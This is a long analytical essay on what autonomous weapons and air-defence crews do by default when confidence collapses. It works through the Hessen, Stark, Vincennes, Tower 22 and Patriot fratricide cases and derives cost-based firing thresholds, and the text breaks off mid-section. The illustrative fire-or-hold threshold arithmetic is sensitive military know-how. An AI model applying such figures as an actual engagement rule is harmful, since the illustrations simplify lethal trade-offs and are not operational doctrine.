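# What an autonomous weapon should do when it becomes unsure: abort, hold or continue

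## What it means for a weapon to lose confidence, and the three things it can do

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own once a person has activated it. Many weapons already in service automate much of that work. The most common are air-defence systems, which detect, track and can intercept aircraft and missiles. Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that at least 89 militaries use them. All such weapons act on evidence from sources such as radar, radio, cameras, a navigation fix or an operator's orders. A confidence collapse is a sudden loss, during an operation, of the evidence or certainty that a weapon's permission to act depends on. The weapon's default action is what it does next if no new human instruction arrives.

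In late February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, newly arrived in the Red Sea to protect merchant ships from Houthi attacks, detected a drone that its crew could not identify. The crew called it, got no answer, and then asked allied forces in the area. Marineforum's *"Hesse" on fire* says the query brought no result, but Naval News' *Missile Woes For German Navy Amid Red Sea Operation* says liaison staff of the American-led naval mission replied that the drone was not theirs. The frigate fired two long-range SM-2 missiles at the drone, an American MQ-9 Reaper, and both missed. The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* reported that the Reaper was flying with its identification transponder off. DW's *German navy almost shot down US drone over Red Sea* (2024) quoted a German defence ministry spokesman as saying that the drone's harmlessness "only became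 clear in hindsight."

People made that decision, but an automated battery in the same place would have had much the same inputs: a radar track, an unanswered call and an unhelpful reply from allies. It would also have needed an instruction for how to act on them.

### Four losses with different cures

The Hessen's crew did not know the target's identity. They knew where the drone was and roughly how fast it was flying, they could talk to their headquarters, and nobody had withdrawn their permission to defend the ship. This kind of doubt is about the world outside the weapon, and further observation can often reduce it.

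When a sensor or navigation system fails, watching for longer doesn't help, because a faulty radar only collects more faulty readings. The system needs a repair or a second, independent instrument. The Hessen had this problem too. A parliamentary briefing printed by marineforum attributed the two misses to a technical error in one of the ship's radar systems. The crew found the fault quickly, but evidently not before they fired. They knew they were unsure of the drone's identity, but not that the radar was faulty.

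A broken link to the operator changes nothing about the target. If the weapon's own sensors gave a 90% chance that a vehicle was a missile launcher one second before the radio failed, they give the same 90% one second after. But the weapon has lost contact with the person who might have known more or called off the attack. Military units have long had rules for losing communications. Under the U.S. Army's 2022 manual for short-range air defence (FM 3-01.44), a firing unit that loses all communications decides for itself under the latest published rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire.

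Last, a weapon can go outside the time or area its commander approved. This can happen even when the target's identity is certain and every instrument is working. The commander judged the strike acceptable for a particular place and hour, and that judgment covered things the weapon may be unable to measure, such as whether a road would be empty. Only a person with authority can renew the permission, however much evidence the weapon gathers about the target. That is why the United States directive on autonomous weapons ties its rule to limits of time and area.

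These losses can occur together, and one can hide another. A jammer may cut the radio link and the satellite signal at the same time. A drone with a bad navigation fix may have left its approved area while its computer still shows it inside. A designer who combines all these losses into a single "confidence" figure therefore loses useful information, because nobody can tell from a figure of 60% whether the drone should look again, switch sensors, call headquarters or return to base.

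A system can also be confidently wrong, in which case no default applies. A default takes effect only when something triggers it, such as a probability falling below a set level, a timer running out, or the vehicle crossing a boundary. If software calculates a 97% chance that an airliner is a bomber and the default triggers below 90%, the attack goes ahead as designed. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes this brittleness as a general property of autonomous systems, which do exactly what their programmers specified even when those instructions no longer fit the situation. In Scharre's worst case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty, and other weapons of the same type make the same error at the same time.

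A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. When such a system reports 90% confidence, it is right nine times in ten. Every rule for stopping when confidence falls below a set level assumes that the system is at least roughly calibrated, even in conditions its designers did not expect. Researchers can test that assumption only by measurement.

People can also be confident and wrong, and it is hard for an observer to tell whether someone who made a mistake was confident or misjudged what to do when in doubt. On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reports that US Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting". Two days after the incident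 the investigation was still open, and it was not known whether the attacking crew had any doubt that could have triggered a default response.

### Abort, hold and continue

A weapon that aborts ends the engagement for good, for instance by disarming, ditching or returning to base. A weapon that holds withholds fire but keeps the ability to fire later, usually while it gathers evidence or requests input from an operator. A weapon that continues carries on under the last instructions it received.

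Military usage is close to these meanings, but the differences can mislead. *Multiservice Brevity Codes*, a list of standard radio terms for American forces, defines "abort" as a call to cease an action, attack, event or mission. In the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense*, "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop an engagement, though it sounds like a pause, and crews must divert or destroy missiles already in the air if technically possible. "Cease fire" sounds more final but is weaker, because the crew stops shooting and keeps tracking while missiles already in flight continue to their target.

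For a missile in flight, aborting means diverting or self-destructing, which is possible only if the designers built in a way to do it. Continuing requires no action from anyone. A missile can barely hold, because it cannot stop in the air and wait for an answer. The last chance to hold is before launch, so if doubt arises later, the only options are to abort or continue. Munitions that can circle over an area are an exception, and for this purpose they behave like drones.

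A drone with fuel left can hold by circling with its camera on the target while it asks for instructions, abort by flying home, or continue with the attack. Holding uses fuel and exposes the drone to enemy fire, and the target may drive away in the meantime. But a drone that aborts can usually come back another day, so the consequences of a mistaken abort are often minor.

Doing nothing when in doubt is safe for most drones but dangerous for a gun that is a ship's last defence. The gun can stop firing, but neither it nor the people around it can leave, so if the approaching object is a missile, aborting means accepting the hit. Holding means keeping the gun aimed at the object while someone tries to identify it, which works only while the object is still some way off. As an illustration, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second and first detected at 15 kilometres arrives in 50 seconds,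 so a hold that lasts any longer has the same result as an abort.

What a weapon does by default when its operator is silent depends on how its designers arranged control. Scharre distinguishes three arrangements. A semi-autonomous system performs a task, then stops and waits for approval, so it holds if the operator is silent. A supervised system continues unless a person intervenes. A fully autonomous system also continues, and no one can intervene in time. The damage a failing system can do depends heavily on how long it runs before someone corrects it, which in the supervised case includes the time a person needs to notice the problem.

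Air defence seems to have been moving from the first arrangement towards the second. Bode and Watts, who catalogued 28 air-defence systems with automated features, conclude that the operator's role has changed from active control to passive supervision. They want operators to be able to abort, but also to understand how the system picks its targets, to understand the situation well enough, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. An abort button is of limited use without the other three, because an operator who cannot tell that the machine is wrong has no reason to press it.

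### Silence on the radio, and two opposite orders

The Reaper's transponder was part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar installation sends out a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft with working equipment answers automatically. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or its crew may have turned it off to avoid detection.

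How strongly a drone's silence suggests that it is hostile depends on how many friendly drones also fail to answer. Suppose that one in five of the unidentified drones in an area is hostile and that hostile drones never answer. If one friendly drone in ten flies silent, a drone that fails to answer has a 71% chance of being hostile. If half of the friendly drones fly silent, the chance falls to 33%, even though the equipment works equally well in both cases. The Red Sea may have been closer to the second case. DW relayed a German newspaper's remark that it was "common knowledge" that American combat drones flew in the region on missions unconnected with the naval operation. The allies' reply has the same weakness, because the liaison staff could speak for their own operation, but the Reaper, by *Der Spiegel*'s account, was on a separate counter-terrorism mission.

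IFF is one of several means of positive identification, which for the U.S. Army also include visual recognition and analysis of an aircraft's electronic emissions. Crews can identify by procedure as well, for instance by checking whether an aircraft keeps to an agreed route, height and time. They normally combine the two. What they may do when both fail depends on the weapons control status, an order that an air-defence commander declares for an area and a period. There are three:

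- Weapons free: crews may fire on any target that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only on targets that they have identified as hostile. The Army calls this the normal status.
- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a higher commander's order.

A crew with no evidence that an aircraft is friendly or hostile may shoot it down under "free" but not under "tight". The order alone reverses the default, because the radar picture and the crew's uncertainty are the same in both cases. Self-defence overrides all three statuses, so a crew could still mistakenly shoot down a harmless aircraft that they believe is attacking them.

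"Free" permits a human crew to fire but does not order it to, so the crew can still choose to wait. Automation can remove that choice. U.S. Army doctrine includes a fire control order called "engage hold", which exists only for two missile-defence systems, Patriot and THAAD. The order prevents a system in automatic mode from engaging a specified target, which suggests that the system would otherwise engage unless someone intervened.

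### What each mistake costs

A commander might choose "free" because failing to shoot can also kill. The U.S. Army's general air-defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), warns of both the "potentially catastrophic consequences of failed engagements" and the constant risk of fratricide, meaning attacks on one's own side. It also warns of compressed timelines and "ambiguous air pictures".

Let p be the probability that the target is hostile. Let W be the loss from a wrongful attack and M the loss from failing to stop a real one. Assume for now that shots always hit and cost nothing. Firing does harm only if the target is not hostile, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × W. Not firing does harm only if the target is hostile, so its expected loss is p × M. Firing is the better choice when

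(1 − p) × W < p × M,

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M).

How likely it must be that the target is hostile before the weapon attacks depends only on the ratio of the two losses. The threshold is 50% if a wrongful attack is as bad as a missed one, and about 95% if it is twenty times as bad. The figures below are illustrative and count losses crudely in lives.

| Situation | W | M | Fire only if p exceeds |
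|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike near civilians | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Ship under missile attack; a mistake would kill 2 aircrew | 2 | 60 | 3% |
| Ship under missile attack; a mistake would kill 290 airline passengers | 290 | 60 | 83% |

The same ship, facing the same missile, should fire at 3% confidence that the target is hostile in one case and hold back at 80% in the other, so no single confidence level is "sure enough" for a weapon in general. The threshold also depends on what the target might be if it is not hostile. Suppose the crew think that a non-hostile aircraft would have a 10% chance of being the airliner and would otherwise carry two people. A mistake would then kill about 31 people on average, and the threshold is 34%. If the chance of an airliner is only 1%, the threshold drops to about 7.5%, so ruling out an airliner can matter as much to the decision as confirming a missile.

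The U.S. Army lets commanders set a different control status for each type of air threat, such as aeroplanes, helicopters, missiles and drones. Setting "free" for drones and "tight" for aeroplanes would roughly apply the cost rule, since a drone has nobody on board.

The 3% threshold may be too low. A crew that always fired at exactly 3% confidence would shoot down thirty friendly aircraft for each real missile it stopped, killing sixty aircrew to save sixty sailors. A navy is unlikely to tolerate that. The rule counts all deaths equally and leaves out the damage to alliances and to friendly pilots' willingness to fly near the ship, both of which would raise W. The law may also forbid a shot that meets the threshold.

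The assumption that every shot hits is less of a problem than it looks. If an interceptor is equally likely to hit a friendly aircraft or a hostile one, the hit rate cancels out and the threshold doesn't change. If it hits slow airliners more often than fast missiles, the threshold rises. With a hit rate of 90% against airliners and 50% against missiles, the threshold in the airliner case goes from 83% to 90%. Wasted shots also leave fewer interceptors for a real attack. Naval News estimated that Germany had around 70 SM-2 missiles left, roughly one load for each of its three air-defence frigates.

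### What waiting is worth

The rule so far has two choices, firing or not firing. Holding is a third, and its value is what the new evidence is worth minus what is lost by waiting.

Suppose, in the earlier example of the ship and the possible airliner, that W is 290, M is 60, and the crew is 90% sure the target is hostile. That is above the 83% threshold, so firing now is better than letting the aircraft come, with an expected loss of 29 lives against 54. Now suppose that a short wait would allow one more check, such as a radio call or a look through a long-range camera, and that the check gives the right answer nine times in ten. If the crew fires when the result is "hostile" and holds fire when it is "not hostile", the expected loss falls to about 8 lives, about 21 fewer than if they fire immediately.

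But the delay may let a real missile get too close to stop. On these figures, waiting is still better unless it would let through more than about 43% of the missiles the ship would otherwise have stopped. So even a crew that is already sure enough to fire should quite often wait.

If the mistake would kill only two aircrew, firing at once becomes the better choice. At the same 90% confidence, it has an expected loss of 0.2 lives, and even a perfect check could save no more than that. A delay that lowered the ship's chance of stopping the missile by just half a percentage point would already be expected to lose more lives than the check could save.

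When the evidence favours not firing, the choice is between holding and aborting. Holding is usually better because it leaves a chance to act on later evidence, but it uses fuel, takes up an operator's attention and keeps the weapon exposed.

For the Hessen this reasoning gives a mixed verdict. The ship carried 240 people and the crew believed that the target was unmanned, so W was small in lives and the simple rule would favour firing even on fairly weak evidence. The case for holding rests on how little the delay would have cost. By marineforum's account the drone was flying at less than 500 kilometres an hour and was passing the ship, not approaching it. Had it turned towards the frigate, the crew would still have had shorter-range weapons in reserve: one missile type with a reach of about 55 kilometres, another with about 13, and a gun. At 500 kilometres an hour a drone takes five minutes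 to cover the distance between those two missile ranges. (The reserve was not perfect. When two hostile drones did approach soon afterwards, the longer-range of those missiles apparently failed, and the ship destroyed one drone with its gun and the other with the short-range missile.)

It is less certain that five minutes would have produced an answer. The crew had already called the drone and asked their allies, and asking again would have gained nothing if the people they asked did not know of the flight. But someone did know of it, and Naval News reported that the frigate broke off the engagement once the Reaper's identity became clear. The press accounts did not describe how that happened, but it suggests the crew could have obtained the missing evidence in roughly the time the slow drone allowed.

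A hold also has to end. The weapon may run low on fuel, or the object may get close enough to fire its own weapons, before the operator replies. Whoever programs a weapon to hold must therefore choose a second default, abort or continue, for when time runs out without a reply.

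## Holding fire and firing in doubt: USS Stark, USS Vincennes and Tower 22

On the evening of 17 May 1987, a single Iraqi Mirage F-1 fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles in the central Persian Gulf, killing 37 of its crew. The Stark never fired a weapon. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf.

Unlike the Hessen's crew, the Stark's crew had identified the fighter as Iraqi and was unsure only of its pilot's intention. The formal investigation, which the US Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act, found that an American radar plane had been tracking the fighter and that another warship, USS Coontz, was relaying its position every few minutes. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the first warning reached the Stark at about eight o'clock, more than an hour before the missiles did.

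Naval staff had told the Stark's crew that a deliberate attack on an American warship was improbable but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The captain had attended a briefing on recent Iraqi flights the day before. The tactical action officer, who was running the ship's combat information centre, still gave the possibility of attack "little or no credence". The watch team assumed the fighter would fly past and prepared to collect data for the report they would have to file.

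At 9:03 pm, with the fighter 43 nautical miles away, an operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning. The officer answered, "No, wait". Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship at a range of 32.5 miles, inside the Exocet's nominal range of 38 miles, and nobody in the room noticed. The fighter launched its first missile at about 9:07. Around then the officer saw the turn on radar and had a colleague call the captain, who could not be found. The officer also ordered radio warnings, the first of which went out at 9:08. Both missiles hit at about 9:09, less than a minute apart.

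The ship had several defences, and none was ready:

- The close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun meant to destroy missiles in their last seconds of flight, was in stand-by throughout. Nobody switched it even to its manual mode. Its operator had gone to the toilet at 8:50.
- One fire-control radar was also in stand-by. The other was searching, and locked on to the fighter only at 9:09.
- A sailor armed the launchers for chaff, which decoys a missile's radar, seconds before the first hit.
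- The ship kept a straight course and never turned to bring its weapons to bear.

The Stark's crew had let their ability to fire lapse, so their inaction was closer to an abort than a hold, although nobody had decided to abort. They also did not feel unsure, so nothing prompted them to prepare.

Shooting down the Mirage at 9:05 would have been hard to justify given what the crew knew. Iraqi aircraft had flown two similar missions that same morning, and the pilot might have been hunting tankers. But issuing a radio warning, locking on with radar and readying the close-in gun would have had almost no downside. These steps might not have saved the ship, because the gun had an intermittent fault caused by a badly connected wire and the crew had not test-fired it since March. The warning might have done more. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Iraqi pilot felt sure the target was inside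 a war zone that Iran had declared, where Iraq treated every ship as hostile. American tracking data put the Stark 10 to 15 miles outside it. The pilot was relying on a default too, and an early radio call was the crew's best chance of correcting it.

### What the Navy changed

The rules in force that night already allowed the Stark to defend itself. Captains were to ask unidentified aircraft to identify themselves, repeat the request and then take "graduated action". The rules also included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The crew did not ask the aircraft to identify itself until the missile was in the air.

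The Navy revised the rules anyway. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, summarised the change a year later in a covering letter to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The new rules clarified captains' authority to act once an aircraft showed hostile intent. The Navy stressed that captains did not "have to be shot at before responding" and that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their people. The published report redacts the rules, so Crowe's summary is its only account of the change. He describes a shift of emphasis more than a new permission.

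In September 1987 the United States also reissued a warning to pilots that aircraft over the Gulf should be ready to identify themselves by radio, and that those that failed to answer or flew in a threatening manner might come under fire. Failing to answer therefore counted against an aircraft, which is reasonable only if innocent pilots are listening to the radio.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

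On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 06:47 GMT Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system with a powerful radar and computers that track many aircraft at once. Its tapes recorded the airliner's height, speed and identification signals second by second, and the investigators compared this record with what the crew said and remembered.

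| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Aegis data | Crew's reports and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Civil identification code | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, climbing; civil code only | The identification supervisor sees a military code and reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
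| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain lets the 20-mile point pass without firing |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, climbing, 371 knots | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain late in this minute |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing, 385 knots | The ship launches two missiles; it later reports the target at 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet and inside its assigned air corridor. All 290 people on board died.

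The investigators could largely explain the F-14 report. The supervisor had selected the airliner on the screen just after take-off, but the device that sent identification queries did not automatically follow a selected aircraft. For almost 90 seconds it kept sending them to the area around the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas probably replied. The code never appeared again, but by then the label "F-14" was on the ship's large display.

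Investigators never satisfactorily explained the altitude reports. An operator may have read out the shrinking distance to the aircraft, and others may have mistaken it for altitude. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort new evidence to fit what they already expect. One supervisor also misremembered the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet, which was the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck.

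The crew tried to reduce their doubt. Nine radio warnings went out, five on the military distress frequency and four on the international one. Several addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". The investigators judged that none made clear which aircraft it was meant for, and that the Airbus pilots were probably too busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the international frequency. At 20 miles the captain, Will Rogers, held fire because the ship had picked up no radar emissions from the aircraft, and the crew then pointed a fire-control radar at it. A fighter pilot might have noticed and turned away, but airliners normally carry no equipment to detect such a radar. An innocent airliner was therefore about as likely as an attacker to fail these tests, so each failure was much weaker evidence of an attack than the crew thought.

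Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe thought Rogers was entitled to link the aircraft to the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and said no such proof came.

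If Crowe is right, better data would have saved nobody, because the default was to fire at any aircraft that kept approaching and did not prove itself harmless. But Rogers had held fire at the 20-mile limit because one piece of evidence was missing. This suggests he was weighing evidence, so a correct report that the aircraft was climbing could well have changed the result.

### Whether the Stark's lesson helped cause it

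The US Department of Defense report gives some direct support to the idea that the Navy over-learned from the Stark. Fogarty lists "the Stark incident" among the things Rogers based his decision on, and mentions it again among the human pressures of those minutes. Crowe explicitly ties the revised rules to it. In terms of the cost rule, every captain in the Gulf had seen from the Stark how much harm could follow from failing to stop a real attack, and under the new guidance preventing one was their duty.

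Some evidence points the other way. Rogers's list of reasons, which the report prints with one item deleted, doesn't mention the Stark. The printed items include the airport, the unanswered warnings, the military code, the reported descent and a warning of Iranian attacks around the 4 July holiday. In the month before, ships under the revised rules had challenged 150 aircraft, two of them commercial, and the report records no airliner lost in those encounters. In April 1988, during a day of battle, USS Wainwright fired at an aircraft that ignored repeated warnings and kept closing, and that aircraft was in fact an Iranian fighter.

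The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same airliner, and its captain judged it no threat. Two of the frigate's crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a regular passenger flight. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was heading straight for the Vincennes, which was in a gun battle. The Sides was not fighting, and its captain reasoned partly from how far away the aircraft would pass.

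The attack on the Stark probably made captains willing to fire with less certainty, and that contributed to the Vincennes shootdown. It does not explain the crew's mistaken reports that the aircraft was sending a military code and diving. Without those errors, the same captain under the same rules of engagement might have waited. Fogarty recommended leaving the rules unchanged.

### A display that gave height but not climb

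According to the official report, Aegis worked as its designers intended. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that this standard is too low. Software can meet its specification and still fail the people who use it, often because of choices made years before the accident.

In Ding's example from Aegis, the consoles showed operators an aircraft's current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out, they had to compare readings taken at different moments, in their heads, on paper or with a calculator, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had pushed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s but lost the argument.

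Ding blames the way the Navy bought the system. RCA developed Aegis by the "waterfall" method, which fixes the requirements first and then moves through design, building and testing. Jaffe recalled sending the Navy a specification and getting one meeting of a few hours in return. Sailors gave their views mainly at the end, when changes were expensive. The tests were also too easy. Three weeks after the shootdown, government auditors reported that crews could often work out when a test attack was coming and from which direction.

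A change of track number may also have misled the crew. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474 and then switched it to 4131, a number that came from the Sides. The old number passed to an American naval aircraft far away over the Gulf of Oman. In Captain Kristen Dotterway's reconstruction, the crew later asked about 4474, believing it was still the airliner, and got the other aircraft's data. The official report rules out a mix-up between two aircraft numbered 4131, but that doesn't refute Dotterway's theory, which concerns 4474. The report's timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, though it never exceeded about 385. The closeness of 445 to 448 fits Dotterway's theory, but it may be a coincidence.

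One objection to Ding is that the crew did not need a better display to catch the error. Crist pointed out that the officer advising Rogers had the altitude on a console directly in front of him and never looked. One glance would have shown about 12,000 feet instead of 7,800. But the Navy's own recommendations lend Ding support. Fogarty asked for an option to show altitude on the large display and for identification queries that follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, close to what Jaffe had asked for. Ding also notes that the report never mentions RCA.

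An automatic system working only from the Aegis data would not have reported a dive. It would still have needed a rule for an aircraft that approached without answering radio calls. The civil transponder code would not have proved that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil codes and air routes. Machines can also misclassify aircraft, as Patriot missile batteries did in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft.

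### Tower 22

Shortly after 5:30 am on 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two unnamed officials who said the base's crew may have mistaken the attacking drone for an American one returning at the same time. By that account, the crew recognised it as a drone but misjudged whose it was.

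The explanation changed about a week after the attack, when *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* (Horton, Nakashima and Oakford) reported an initial military assessment that the drone had flown too low to be detected. An airman who had served at the base told The Intercept (2024) that one of its radars was broken 80 percent of the time.

The Army's full investigation upheld neither version. As *The Washington Post* reported in an article carried by Stars and Stripes (2025), the radar did pick up an unknown object approaching from the south, a minute after the watch team had seen the American drone finish its surveillance flight. The team was using the base's powerful camera to follow that drone in to land. Nobody assessed the unknown object, and about four minutes later it exploded in the living quarters. The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or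 assess the unidentified aircraft". The soldiers said they had seen no drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

So the American drone did play a part as a distraction, and the militants may have timed their attack to coincide with its landing. The Army withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report, so parts of its reasoning remain secret. The crew were exhausted from 12-hour night shifts and could not tell from their radars whether an object was a drone. An enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". They resembled the Stark's crew more than the Vincennes's, because they had the evidence but it never made them doubtful enough to feel they had to act.

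The base could not shoot down drones. The Army had turned down its request for a system that could do so four months earlier, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. The base had an alarm and electronic equipment that could disable or divert drones.

First accounts of such attacks are often unreliable. When a drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait in March 2026, the defence secretary first called the weapon a "projectile". The Pentagon did not confirm a drone strike until the next day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

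### What waiting could have taught each crew

The fighter launched its first missile at the Stark about four minutes after "No, wait" and two minutes after its turn. The crew could learn little just by watching, because an Iraqi pilot looking for a tanker would fly much the same course as one about to hit a frigate by mistake. To learn more, they had to act, such as by calling the pilot or locking a radar on to the aircraft to see whether it turned away. Holding fire was defensible for most of those four minutes, provided the crew used the time to find out more and get their weapons ready.

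Rogers had less time but could have learned more by comparing two altitude readings. The airliner was climbing about 300 feet per mile, while the crew had reports that it was descending 1,000 feet per mile. At 385 knots an aircraft covers a mile in a little over nine seconds, so two readings ten seconds apart would have shown either a rise of about 300 feet or a fall of about 1,000. Crowe put the time between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds, which was long enough for this check.

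How much longer Rogers could have waited depends on the weapon an attacker would have used. An F-14 would have had to come within two miles of the ship to drop ordinary bombs, and at the aircraft's speed it would have reached that distance about 75 seconds after the Vincennes fired. That left Rogers perhaps half a minute to spare, after allowing some 20 seconds for his missiles to reach their target and a margin for a second shot. He had no time to spare against a Maverick, a television-guided missile with a range of up to 13 miles. The pilot had to see the target to use one, and visibility that morning was eight to ten miles, so Rogers fired at about the distance where such an attack became possible. Crowe also thought the ship was close to the point where it could no longer use its own missiles. The case for firing at ten miles therefore rests on the Maverick, and the objection to it is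 that the easiest check the crew could have made would not have required any delay.

At Tower 22, the crew might have identified the drone within the four minutes available by pointing the camera south. But they did not need to identify it before sounding the alarm. A false alarm would have woken about 350 people, who could have gone back to bed once the camera showed that the object was a bird. If a commander would accept a hundred false alarms to prevent one such attack, then under the cost rule the crew should sound the alarm whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. Too many false alarms would lead people to ignore them, so the real threshold should be somewhat higher. The chance was very probably above that threshold, because an unknown object was heading for the base 90 minutes after an intelligence warning that militias were discussing an attack.

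## Air-defence units cut off from headquarters: Patriot in 2003 and Flight 752 in 2020

The crew of the USS Vincennes misjudged an airliner although their computer had the right data. During the American-led invasion of Iraq in the spring of 2003, crews of the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence system twice acted on wrong information from their computer, killing three airmen on their own side.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers, and can shoot down aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. It normally gets its orders and much of its information from a battalion headquarters. The battery that shot down a British Tornado on 22 March had only an improvised connection to its headquarters.

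### A Tornado that looked like a missile

The Tornado, ZG710, was one of a pair of Royal Air Force jets returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at about 17,900 feet, killing both crew members instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

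The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the crew had reason to think they were the target. Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other features, including a failure to answer IFF queries. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

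The crew queried the object, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed a battery to shoot down an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, so the crew fired. The Board found that the crew had complied with the rules, but that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

The Patriot battery and the Tornado both had IFF problems. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted form of IFF called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries throughout, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures gave the aircrew no warning. Ground staff had checked the equipment before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the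 aircraft answered any query during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for returning with a failed IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

The missing Mode 1 codes may have mattered less than the Board suggested by listing them as a contributory factor. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either. The codes would have saved the aircraft only if the fault was confined to Mode 4.

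The lack of communications probably mattered more, because most of the evidence against firing would have come over a proper link to the battalion. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its battalion, not that a computer made the decision. The Board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a wider view of the airspace. The poor connection may also explain why the Mode 1 codes never arrived.

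The crew might also have avoided shooting down the Tornado by holding fire for part of the minute they had. The Board concluded that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms.

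One rough guide to the harm a mistaken hold would have done comes from two days later, when an American F-16 pilot, believing that a Patriot radar had targeted his plane, fired a missile at the battery. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the missile damaged the radar and hurt nobody. Had the track been a real anti-radiation missile, it might have killed the crew or left nearby troops without protection from ballistic missiles. Under the cost rule, with two aircrew at risk, a crew should fire if it is more than 50% confident that the track is a missile and a hit on the battery would lead to two deaths on average. If a hit would lead to twenty deaths, the threshold falls to about 9%. Even the lower threshold does not justify firing early, since the crew could have watched the track for part of the minute and still fired.

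The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" without negligence. The RAF Board listed eight contributory factors, five of them about Patriot's software, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures. The British account is more convincing, because transponder failures are ordinary and the rest of the system should have been able to cope with one.

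### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Patriot has two engagement modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the automatic mode rather than switching to semi-automatic, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, but they told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer could then select a target, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

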